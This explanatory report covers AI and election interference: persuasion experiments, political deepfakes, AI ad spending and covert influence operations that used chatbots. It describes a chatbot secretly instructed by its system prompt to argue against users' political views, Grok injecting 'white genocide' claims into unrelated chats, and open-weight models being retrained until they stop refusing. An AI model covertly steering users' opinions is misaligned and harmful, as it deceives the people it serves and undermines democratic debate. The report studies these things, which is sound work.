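# AI and Election Interference: Refusing Political Manipulation, and the Evidence on AI Persuasion

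## What counts as election interference, and how is persuasion measured?

Election interference means deceiving or obstructing voters, or covertly manipulating public debate, to affect an election. Political persuasion means changing someone's political opinion or action by argument or appeal, whether honest or not. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, can be used for both. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, political operatives have used such software to clone a president's voice and create fake journalists, and political scientists have run experiments in which chatbots argue with individual voters. The companies that make the leading chatbots forbid some political uses and train their products to refuse them.

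American intelligence agencies define election interference more narrowly. The Foreign Malign Influence Center's *FMI Primer* (2024) limits "election interference" to efforts to degrade or disrupt the country's ability to hold an election, and uses "election influence" for foreign efforts to shape the outcome or undermine confidence in it. Officials could therefore report no foreign interference in 2020, even though Iran, Russia and to a lesser extent China all engaged in election influence that year, as the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out. Most of what people fear from AI would count as influence under these definitions.

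### Four practices, and what is wrong with each

False information about how to vote is the clearest case of election interference. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, Democrats received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them to wait until November to vote. Voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in the general election, so anyone who followed the advice gave up a vote needlessly. AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI* puts the number of targets at about 5,000. Steve Kramer, an operative with ties to a former rival of Biden's, admitted to creating the call, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, fined him $6 million. The call had limited impact, according to The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026), but it was wrong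 regardless of its impact or anyone's view of Biden.

Fabricated evidence about a candidate is a picture or recording of something that never happened. It is usually wrong for the same reason, though real cases can be less clear. In 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. In the video, according to Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026), he appears to stand before an American flag and read out his own five-year-old tweets. Talarico never made the recording, but he did write the tweets, which leaves more room for argument than if the committee had also invented the words. A defender can call the video accurate quotation with an unusual illustration, and a critic can answer that viewers come away believing they watched him say the words,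 in a tone that somebody else chose.

A covert operation deceives people about who is speaking. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping an effort by Iranian operatives to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world under the names of seven fake reporters. The operatives had used ChatGPT to create the reporters and write their stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Even if every story had been accurate, editors and readers would have misjudged it because they would have mistaken a state's agents for independent journalists.

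People disagree about open persuasion, which deceives nobody about its source. Under a 2024 FCC decision, political calls in an AI voice may go to a cellphone only if its owner has agreed to such calls. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to waive that condition before the midterms. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) traces the request through the agency's filings. Senator Chuck Schumer objected that campaigns could put words in their opponents' mouths. The FCC said it had "zero plans" to act. Schumer's objection was to impersonation and doesn't address whether a campaign may use an AI voice that is plainly its own. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) that persuasion is essential to democracy because it is how societies settle disputes without force. People who accept this can still worry about machine persuasion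 that is inaccurate, or so cheap that one side drowns out the other.

Sometimes disclosure alone separates advocacy from interference. A chatbot that argues for a tax cut before an election is an advocate if it announces its sponsor, but the same argument is covert manipulation if its maker has secretly instructed it to favor the tax cut.

### Where a chatbot's behavior comes from

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeatedly making such predictions. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are the numbers that define how the model behaves, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. A chatbot is a product built around a model, with a window to type in and often filters that block some requests or answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this combination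 an AI system to distinguish it from the model inside. Testing the system and testing the model can give different results, because a filter can stop a request that the model alone would have answered.

After the bulk learning, the developer trains the model further to be helpful, keep a certain tone, and refuse certain requests. This stage, called post-training, changes the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the chatbot's operator places ahead of the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. The operator can rewrite it in minutes without changing the weights.

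*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which a few lines of the system prompt determined whether a chatbot tried to change users' political views. All participants used the same chatbot platform, running on the same two models. For some, the system prompt also told the chatbot to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The worry that a chatbot might do something like this has a precedent. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

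Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Whoever runs the model writes the system prompt and can train it further until it no longer refuses. The original developer can't monitor conversations or cut off a user by closing an account.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

The same study ended with a standard persuasion experiment. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about basic income on a five-point scale. The study then randomly assigned some to talk with a chatbot that openly argued against their position and others to chat about their impressions of autumn. Everyone rated the statements again immediately afterwards. The comparison between these two groups included 1,406 people.

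Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways the researchers did not think of. The conversation about autumn is the control, or placebo. People in both groups answer a little differently when asked the same question twice, so subtracting the control group's change from the other group's leaves the effect of the argument. The rating taken beforehand adds precision, because people differ from one another far more than a conversation changes any of them.

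A remaining weakness is that participants can usually tell what the persuasive chatbot is meant to do, and some may change their answers to oblige. Researchers who study door-to-door campaigning often reduce this problem by running the survey separately from the visit, so voters do not connect the two.

A made-up example shows how the results become numbers. Two groups of five voters rate a candidate from 0 to 100, and anyone whose final rating is above 50 will vote for that candidate. For simplicity, both groups start with identical ratings.

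| Rating before | After the control chat | After the persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 16 |
| 30 | 32 | 36 |
| 48 | 50 | 54 |
| 70 | 72 | 76 |
| 92 | 94 | 98 |
| **Average: 50** | **52** | **56** |

The average rating rose by 6 points after the persuasive chat, but it also rose by 2 points in the control group, which heard no argument, so the effect is 4 points. To compare studies that use different scales, such as a 0–100 scale and a five-point scale, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the ratings spread around their average. Here the SD is about 29 points, and 4 divided by 29 gives an effect of 0.14 SD. When people already hold similar views, the SD is small, so a modest shift can look large.

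Two of the five control voters (40%) end above 50, compared with three of the five in the persuasion group (60%). A shift of 4 points on the scale therefore produces an effect of 20 percentage points on the vote. If the middle voter in each group had started at 40 instead of 48, their ratings would have ended at 42 and 46, both below the line. The effect on the scale would still be 4 points, or 0.14 SD, but no votes would change. The effect on votes depends on how many people are close to the line, and you can't tell that from an average. Papers report both kinds of result as "points", so readers have to check each time whether this means points on a scale or a share of people.

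Real data from the basic-income conversation show the same spread of figures. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. They also treated one of the three statements, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal, counting supporters as votes in favor and everyone else, including neutral people, as votes against. By this measure, the conversation moved a net 21 percent of people to the chatbot's side. The measure counts a shift from neutral to mild support as a whole vote but does not register a shift from strong to mild opposition.

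For outcomes that are already yes or no, effects in standard deviations (SD) convert easily to percentage points. If voters split 50–50, the SD of their choice is 0.5, so one percentage point of the vote equals 0.02 SD. By that rule, 0.36 SD would be 18 points, not far from the 21.

Even a correct count of this kind measures only what people say they intend to do. They may not vote, or may return to their old opinion before election day.

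### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Estimates of AI persuasion need a benchmark, and the usual one is Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). They pooled 40 earlier field experiments, in which campaigns contacted voters by mail, phone, doorstep visit or advertisement, and added nine of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact within the last two months before a general election shifted the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best estimate is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

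The nine new studies, two of which were not randomized, tested face-to-face canvassing, which many researchers had expected to work best. The campaign group Working America first enrolled voters in a survey presented as a general opinion poll. Canvassers then visited these voters, asked which issue mattered most to them, and argued for a candidate on that issue. In the randomized studies, a comparison group heard an unrelated message instead. A later survey asked everyone who had opened the door about the candidates. In the experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point against the canvassers' candidate. Pooling old and new studies of personal contact gives an average effect of 0.58 percentage points in the candidate's favor. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

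The effect of campaign contact depends heavily on timing. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democrat by 0.12 SD, roughly 6 points, when researchers asked voters soon afterwards. The effect had disappeared by election day. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters near a general election already know each candidate's party and have heard both sides, so one more message adds little. On ballot measures, which carry no party label, campaign contact moved the vote by an average of 3.2 points.

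Survey experiments on television advertising produced similar results. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments conducted over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, with 34,000 people and 49 real ads. Each week a new national sample watched one or two campaign ads, or a car-insurance ad as the placebo, and then answered a short survey. The campaign ads moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero even in a study this large. The researchers had expected favorability to shift before vote choice, since disliking a candidate slightly less is easier than switching sides. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and living in a swing state made no clear difference.

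These experiments measured the effect of one extra ad in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) note that small effects per person can add up across many ads, enough to matter in a close race. But there is no sign of a larger effect per ad in actual votes. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized digital ads with more than 1.1 million impressions and found a small effect on the Democratic vote share in precinct results.

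The 21-point effect of a single chatbot conversation is more fairly compared with the 3.2 points for ballot measures than with the near-zero baseline, because basic income is a policy and not a candidate with a party label. The chatbot's effect is still much larger, partly because participants were paid to talk to it and the researchers asked for their opinions immediately afterward.

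## Have fake images, voices and videos changed votes?

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that shows something that did not happen. Nobody has shown that one changed the result of an election, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because a deepfake released to the public, unlike a message in an experiment, has no control group. Researchers have only the election result, which has many causes, and at best a rough count of views.

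### The Slovak recording

The most famous case is from Slovakia. On 28 September 2023, two days before a parliamentary election, the former justice minister Štefan Harabin, a well-known pro-Kremlin politician, posted a recording on the messaging service Telegram. In it, the voice of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, described buying votes in Roma villages, according to *Fake Voices of Europe* by the press-freedom group IPI. The other voice was that of the journalist Monika Tódová, who had supposedly taken money to influence the election.

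The conversation never took place. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* reports that somebody pieced it together from other recordings and edited it with AI, so crudely that Tódová thought nobody could believe it. She and Šimečka denied that it was real, and the news agency AFP quickly flagged it as fake. But Slovak law restricts media discussion of the election just before the vote, which made it harder for the denials to spread as widely as the recording. It is still unclear who made it. *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, from the fact-checking network CEDMO, reports that police were to investigate the recording for a third time.

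Estimates of its reach differ. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reported that tens of thousands of people heard it, while CEDMO puts the number above 100,000. It also spread by chain email, and nobody can count how many people it reached that way.

Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won the election after exit polls had put Šimečka ahead. That reversal is poor evidence that a deepfake swung the election, though it is a large part of why commentators wondered whether this was the first such case. Exit polls question people who have already voted, so any votes the recording changed would have shown up in the exit polls as well as the count. The recording therefore can't explain the gap between them. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) offers a simpler explanation: Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters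 and were less willing to talk to them.

Fico's party finished nearly 150,000 votes ahead of Šimečka's. To create that gap from a tie, the recording would have had to move about 75,000 people from one party to the other, or keep twice as many at home. If 100,000 people heard it, three in four would have had to switch, whereas ordinary campaign contact close to an election persuades perhaps one voter in 800. The true audience may have been much larger, but it is very unlikely that the recording decided who came first. A shift of ten or twenty thousand votes is harder to rule out, and under proportional representation that can be enough to change who wins a seat.

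*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording mattered because it brought disenchanted voters to the polls, though the paper calls its own analysis speculative for lack of data. De Nadal and Jančárik say that conditions long predating the recording made Slovakia fertile ground for it. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. These conditions could also have limited the damage, since many of those ready to believe the recording already believed something like it. De Nadal and Jančárik don't conclude that the recording was harmless. Fico said nothing about it, but other prominent politicians shared it, and De Nadal and Jančárik think research on misinformation has paid too little attention to politicians and private messaging.

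### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, Democrats there received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that the operative Steve Kramer had paid him $150 to make the imitation and that the work took less than 20 minutes.

Biden was not on the ballot, but he won on write-in votes by a margin of more than 50,000, about ten times the roughly 5,000 people AARP counts as targets. He would still have won if all of them had stayed at home. American states record who voted, so a researcher with Kramer's call list could in principle test whether the calls kept anyone at home by comparing the turnout of people on the list with that of similar Democrats who got no call. No such comparison seems to exist.

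The official response was much larger than any effect the robocall could have had on the result. Within weeks, the FCC restricted AI voices in robocalls. Kramer was fined $6 million, and the company that carried the calls paid $1 million. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, calls the robocall a flashpoint and counts sixteen states that passed laws on AI in elections. But a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025. His lawyer had argued that the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, so there was no real election in which to suppress votes.

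### The Talarico video

The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released the deepfake video of James Talarico under its own name. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) reports that the video is nearly a minute and a half long and is the latest of several in which the committee turned Democrats' online quotes into video.

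The committee's communications director defended the video to Reuters, saying in *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* that Democrats were panicking at "James Talarico's own words". The old posts are his words, but the fake Talarico also comments on them. He adds "So true" after one line about white men, and in the NRSC's transcript he introduces the last post as the "best for last". These asides make him look pleased with statements he wrote years before, and the defense of accurate quotation doesn't cover them. The committee did include a label, but Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called it "all but invisible" in *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*.

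Later fakes of Talarico were no longer limited to real posts. The group Citizens for Sanity released six AI-generated ads mocking him within several days, according to PolitiFact. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes one that showed him in a dress, singing about transgender children. His opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which a fake Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. A Russia-linked video of him followed in October.

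No one has published an estimate of how the March video affected Talarico's support, and it would be difficult to make one now. Advertisers spent about $96 million on the Texas Senate race in two weeks of September and October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and the effect of a single online video is hard to separate from the effect of that advertising. The committee could have tested the video beforehand by showing it to a random half of a sample of Texans. If it did, it has not released the results.

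### How much AI advertising is there?

Talarico's race was part of a much wider change. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. It published three counts during 2026:

| Count | Ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
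| May | 33 | about $20 million | – | – |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 88% |

After the election, Deck (2026) reported the journalism institute Poynter's final spending total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

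According to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads by following news reports about them, searching for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and looking for artificial visuals in the television, streaming and online ads it already tracks. When a coder suspects that an ad used AI, the team confirms it before adding the ad to the list. AdImpact, a commercial tracking firm, estimates the spending on each ad.

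The project says its count is too low because no federal rule makes advertisers disclose AI, and most don't. Only 27% of the 220 ads had a disclaimer, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the team catches obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back, but misses subtler uses.

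In another sense the total is too high, because it includes the full spending on any ad that was even partly made with AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the example of an AI-generated handshake used in place of stock footage, which doesn't mislead viewers about anything important. Campaigns therefore paid $137 million to run ads with some AI in them, but we can't tell from this figure how much went to showing fabricated events. It is also a small part of all campaign ad spending, since advertisers in Senate races alone spent about $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October.

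The project's method may explain part of the partisan gap. If Democrats mostly use AI for backgrounds and voiceovers, and Republicans for fake depictions of opponents, the project will miss more of the Democratic ads. But some of the gap is surely real. Greenwood cites a survey in which more Republican than Democratic consultants reported using AI every day, and Travis Ridout, another project director, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more tolerant of such ads because their leaders support AI.

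The "3,000 times" comparison with 2024 is imprecise because the 2024 figure was close to zero, so a small error in it changes the ratio enormously. New York University researchers looking for AI in 2024 political ads had to scroll through Meta's and Google's ad libraries for a small gray label, because neither library let them filter for it. Their archive contained 71 uses of AI, many of which had already made national news, according to CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*. A search like that will miss some uses, but even if AI ads were a hundred times more common in 2024 than anyone noticed, 2026 would still show a huge increase.

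Spending on the ads doesn't show whether they persuade voters, and they could even backfire. Greenwood describes a survey of likely 2026 voters in which 95% called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. But these voters may still think less of the opponent after watching such a video.

### What experiments have found

Experiments can supply the comparison that real campaigns lack. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) is the most direct test of whether deepfakes deceive people better than older kinds of fake. A representative sample of 5,750 Americans saw a simulated news feed. Some saw a deepfake of Senator Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal, and others got the same story as an audio recording or a text headline. Close to half believed the deepfake, but about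 as many believed the other versions, and the video did not make people feel any worse about Warren than the text did.

Deepfakes were no more deceptive than false headlines in this experiment because the headlines already fooled a great many people, so the result is not reassuring. It also dates from a time when making a convincing deepfake took specialist work. The video generators of 2026 are better, and their biggest effect has been to increase the number of fakes a campaign can afford to make.

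A deepfake may do harm even when it doesn't fool people, by making them trust news less. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. About one in six were deceived, and about a third were unsure whether it was real. Those who were unsure later reported less trust in news on social media. Ridout worries that voters in 2026 may react the same way and decide to believe nothing because they can't tell what is true.

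In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), Dobber and colleagues showed some participants a fake video in which a Dutch Christian Democrat seemed to joke about the crucifixion. Those participants rated him lower than a control group did. Their opinion of his party did not change overall, and fell only among the religious voters whom such a video would target. With 278 participants, the study was far too small to measure the effect precisely, and because they rated the politician straight after the video, it doesn't show whether a deepfake would change votes.

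In a larger study, *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) used 72 political clips and randomly gave 7,609 Americans a video, a transcript or neither. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read it, but video had a much smaller advantage in changing their attitudes. The clips were not deepfakes, but the finding suggests that a perfect fake would gain much more in credibility than in persuasiveness.

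Knowing that a video is fake may protect viewers only partly, because the feelings it causes may remain even when they don't believe it. One expert told Axios, for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative emotions behind.

Deepfakes may also help politicians caught on tape, who can claim that a real recording is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Donald Trump made a similar claim in August 2024, when he falsely said that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was AI-generated.

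Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Across five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving politicians. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, and others read an apology or no response. When participants had read about the scandal in text, the false denial raised support for the politician more than an apology did. When they had watched a video of the scandal, the denial mostly failed to raise support.

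That result is reassuring only as long as people think video is hard to fake. The experiments predate the spread of AI campaign ads, and voters who have seen a dozen deepfakes like the Talarico one may be readier to believe a politician who says a real video is fake. Work by Barari and colleagues hints at how this might happen. When they asked people to sort real political clips from deepfakes, partisanship strongly affected whether people recognized the real clips as real, but had little effect on whether they spotted the fakes. Repeating the Schiff experiment with 2026 voters would be cheap and useful.

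### After 2024, and after the 2026 midterms

Many commentators expected deepfakes to disrupt elections in 2024. After the Slovak vote, the technology journalist Casey Newton predicted that the same thing would probably soon happen in many more countries. By December, PolitiFact had published a review headlined "Not the AI election". Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections.

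*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examines every 2024 case in a database kept by the magazine Wired. Half of the uses were not deceptive. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI presenters to report without showing their faces. For the deceptive half, the paper estimates that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI. It concludes that political misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on the supply. This seems right for a misleading photograph or a short audio clip. It is less convincing for a lifelike fake of an opponent talking for a minute and a half, which would once have needed a skilled impersonator or an effects studio. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee turned critic of the company, told Xinhua for *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that information operations can now have a quality that was impossible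 in 2016, at very low cost.

According to the reviews, nobody found a deepfake that demonstrably swung a major election in 2024. Deepfakes may still have had a modest effect, which the available tools could not have detected. A poll of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would not show that a fake video had reduced a candidate's support by half a point. Some elections are decided by that much. In an evenly divided electorate, a randomized experiment using a simple comparison would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

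A deepfake that shifted the vote by ten points would have shown up in polls, and none did. Effects of a point or less remain possible, as do larger effects in local races that nobody polls.

Election results don't show whether fakes changed votes either. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how the Virginia Republican John Reid debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, in 2025, and how Andrew Cuomo briefly posted a deepfake ad against a rival for mayor of New York that year. Both men lost. In 2026 Republicans ran most of the known AI ads, and Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. The AI content may have had no effect, or the losses might have been worse without it. Campaigns that expect to lose may also be more willing to risk using AI.

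In *After the Vote*, the monitoring company Open Measures reported many rumors of fraud in the midterms but no disruptive mobilization. These rumors grew out of ordinary events and required no fabricated images. When polling places had power outages and machine errors, thousands of accounts speculated that someone had caused these problems to keep Republicans from voting. On election night, many of the same accounts called the vote totals statistically implausible. The rumors lost much of their force once Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, and they didn't regain a wide audience when he later shared posts that questioned the voting machines.

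## How do covert influence operations use AI?

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its organizers invent people or institutions, write material for them in the audience's language, get it published, post replies and comments, and report results to whoever is paying. AI now helps with all of this. It helps least with reaching a real audience, and most of the operations that OpenAI has exposed reached very few people.

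### Seven invented reporters

The best-documented exception is the Iranian operation with the seven fake reporters. OpenAI exposed it on 8 October 2026, less than four weeks before the US midterms, and named it Bogus Bylines in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

Most of the reporters were supposedly American freelancers, and one supposedly lived in New Zealand. The operators had ChatGPT write a professional biography for a writer called Michael Harrison, and they gave him profiles on Medium, X and Facebook. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) explains that an editor who looked up such a name could find earlier articles, a biography and several profiles that seemed to confirm one another.

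The operators then gave ChatGPT drafts in English and asked it to check them against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. After approving its suggested changes, they asked it for a covering email to the editor. The earliest known article appeared in July 2025, and articles began appearing more often in March 2026, after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States.

One column, under the name Ervin B. Hoskins, ran in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The Washington Post found that the publisher, David Adlerstein, had received it from PeaceVoice, an organization that had supplied his paper with articles for years. He found the column thoughtful and did not check who Hoskins was, because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice did not know who he was either, and has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

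The total of almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets includes syndicated pieces as well as posts that no editor had approved. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes the progressive American site Daily Kos, which pointed out that Hoskins had posted in its community section, where anyone can publish without review. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake writers.

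Most of the articles were about the war, and American politics was a lesser theme, so this is only partly a case of election interference. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a firm working for hire, but couldn't identify it.

Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI did more than save the Iranians time. It helped them produce English that legitimate outlets were willing to publish, which he thinks would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago.

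### What AI makes cheaper, and what stays hard

Most operators have added AI to methods they already used. OpenAI reached this conclusion in an October 2025 threat report, which CyberScoop covered, and later cases fit it.

**Personas.** AI can produce a biography and a profile picture at almost no cost, and it can also imitate a real person. Mina describes a case from Anthropic's reporting in which an operator gave the company's model Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to copy his writing. The operator used the results to talk with people who did not know they were dealing with an impersonation. It is harder to give a persona a believable past and to hide where its accounts are run from. Hoskins was supposedly American, but transparency information on his social media accounts pointed to Iran, and Meta removed his Instagram account in August, before OpenAI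 published its findings.

AI saves covert influence operations the most work in writing and translation. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write posts in the voices of invented Americans and Chinese immigrants. A Russian operation told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that the operators were Russian. That operation also promoted a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. ChatGPT had not written all the text on the institute's website, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) points to an article there about Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call an alliance of the red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition. A current language model would be unlikely to leave the word in Russian.

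Operators still use older shortcuts, though. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. If an operator only needs a website to look scholarly, copying real scholarship takes less work than generating it.

**Placement.** A model can fit an article to an outlet's guidelines, as one did for the Iranians, but an editor still has to accept it. Some operators look for outlets that are easier to get into. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that wrote long Spanish articles, which news sites in Latin America published. Other operators plant text online, hoping chatbots will repeat it.

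**Replies.** Commenting on another person's post reaches that person's audience. The Burke Institute's operators used ChatGPT to reply to real writers on Substack, a newsletter platform, and usually asked people to follow the institute's channel. The people behind the accounts in the June 2026 report used invented personas to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States, and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

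Nobody knows how much fake commenting involves AI. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments on the Facebook and Instagram accounts of European public broadcasters and found systematic manipulation. Iran was the most common topic. But bots were posting prepared text long before language models existed, so a coordinated network is not evidence of AI.

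**Measuring results.** Operators also have to convince their bosses that the work is succeeding. The Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed alongside the Iranian ones used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and in some they took credit for events they had not caused. AI makes such reports quicker to write, but it doesn't show whether the operation changed anyone's mind. Linvill observed that using ChatGPT also helped get the operators caught, because OpenAI could read their prompts.

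### How far the operations reached

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company as an investigator. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains several of the categories. A Category 1 campaign stays within a single community or platform. A Category 2 campaign spreads to several communities on one platform, or to one community on several platforms. A Category 3 campaign appears on several platforms and shows some sign of a real audience. In Category 4, established media have picked up the material, and in Category 5, a celebrity or politician has amplified it. A Category 6 campaign provokes a policy response, violence or some other concrete action.

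Few campaigns are rated above 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). In a typical failure, an operation called STORM-2035 posted AI-written tweets praising Iran from accounts posing as Latinos. OpenAI disrupted the operation in 2025. The Russian operation that OpenAI calls Dark Clark has the highest rating of the four operations below.

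| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Response | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035 (Iran) | Writing tweets | Typically 150–350 views and no likes, shares or comments | 1 |
| Burke Institute (Russia) | Writing posts to promote a fake think tank | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Polishing and pitching articles | Almost 100 articles in real outlets, often with little reaction | 4 |
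| Dark Clark (Russia) | Writing internal reports | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response | 5 |

Dark Clark took its name from Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly led a Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. Real employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced most of the center's original content. Johnson also describes fake audio clips. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to shut off La Paz's water supply. The Bolivian government had to deny the claim.

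The operation's most far-reaching success began in Peruvian schools. According to NPR, the operators reported that they had impersonated an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one of the events took place. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

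In these four cases, operations that used more AI-written text did not reach more people. The one that relied on mass-produced tweets reached almost no one. The one with the greatest reach hired staff, deceived schools, and generated only a minority of its work with AI. Four cases that one company chose to publish can't establish a general rule, but OpenAI also found that campaigns aimed at established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake accounts.

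The ratings record where a story traveled and who reacted, but not how many people read it or what they thought afterwards. Bogus Bylines was rated 4 largely because it got into real publications, though Johnson reports that readers often barely responded. The impersonation of the Iranian activist would score close to the bottom of the scale however much harm it did, because it took place in conversations that were never meant to spread. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but says it is still an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

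### Romania's annulled election

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, two days before the planned runoff. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, had come first with about 23% of the vote. People often cite the case as proof that AI can overturn an election. The court found that the campaign had involved opaque and unlawful use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, as well as undeclared funding.

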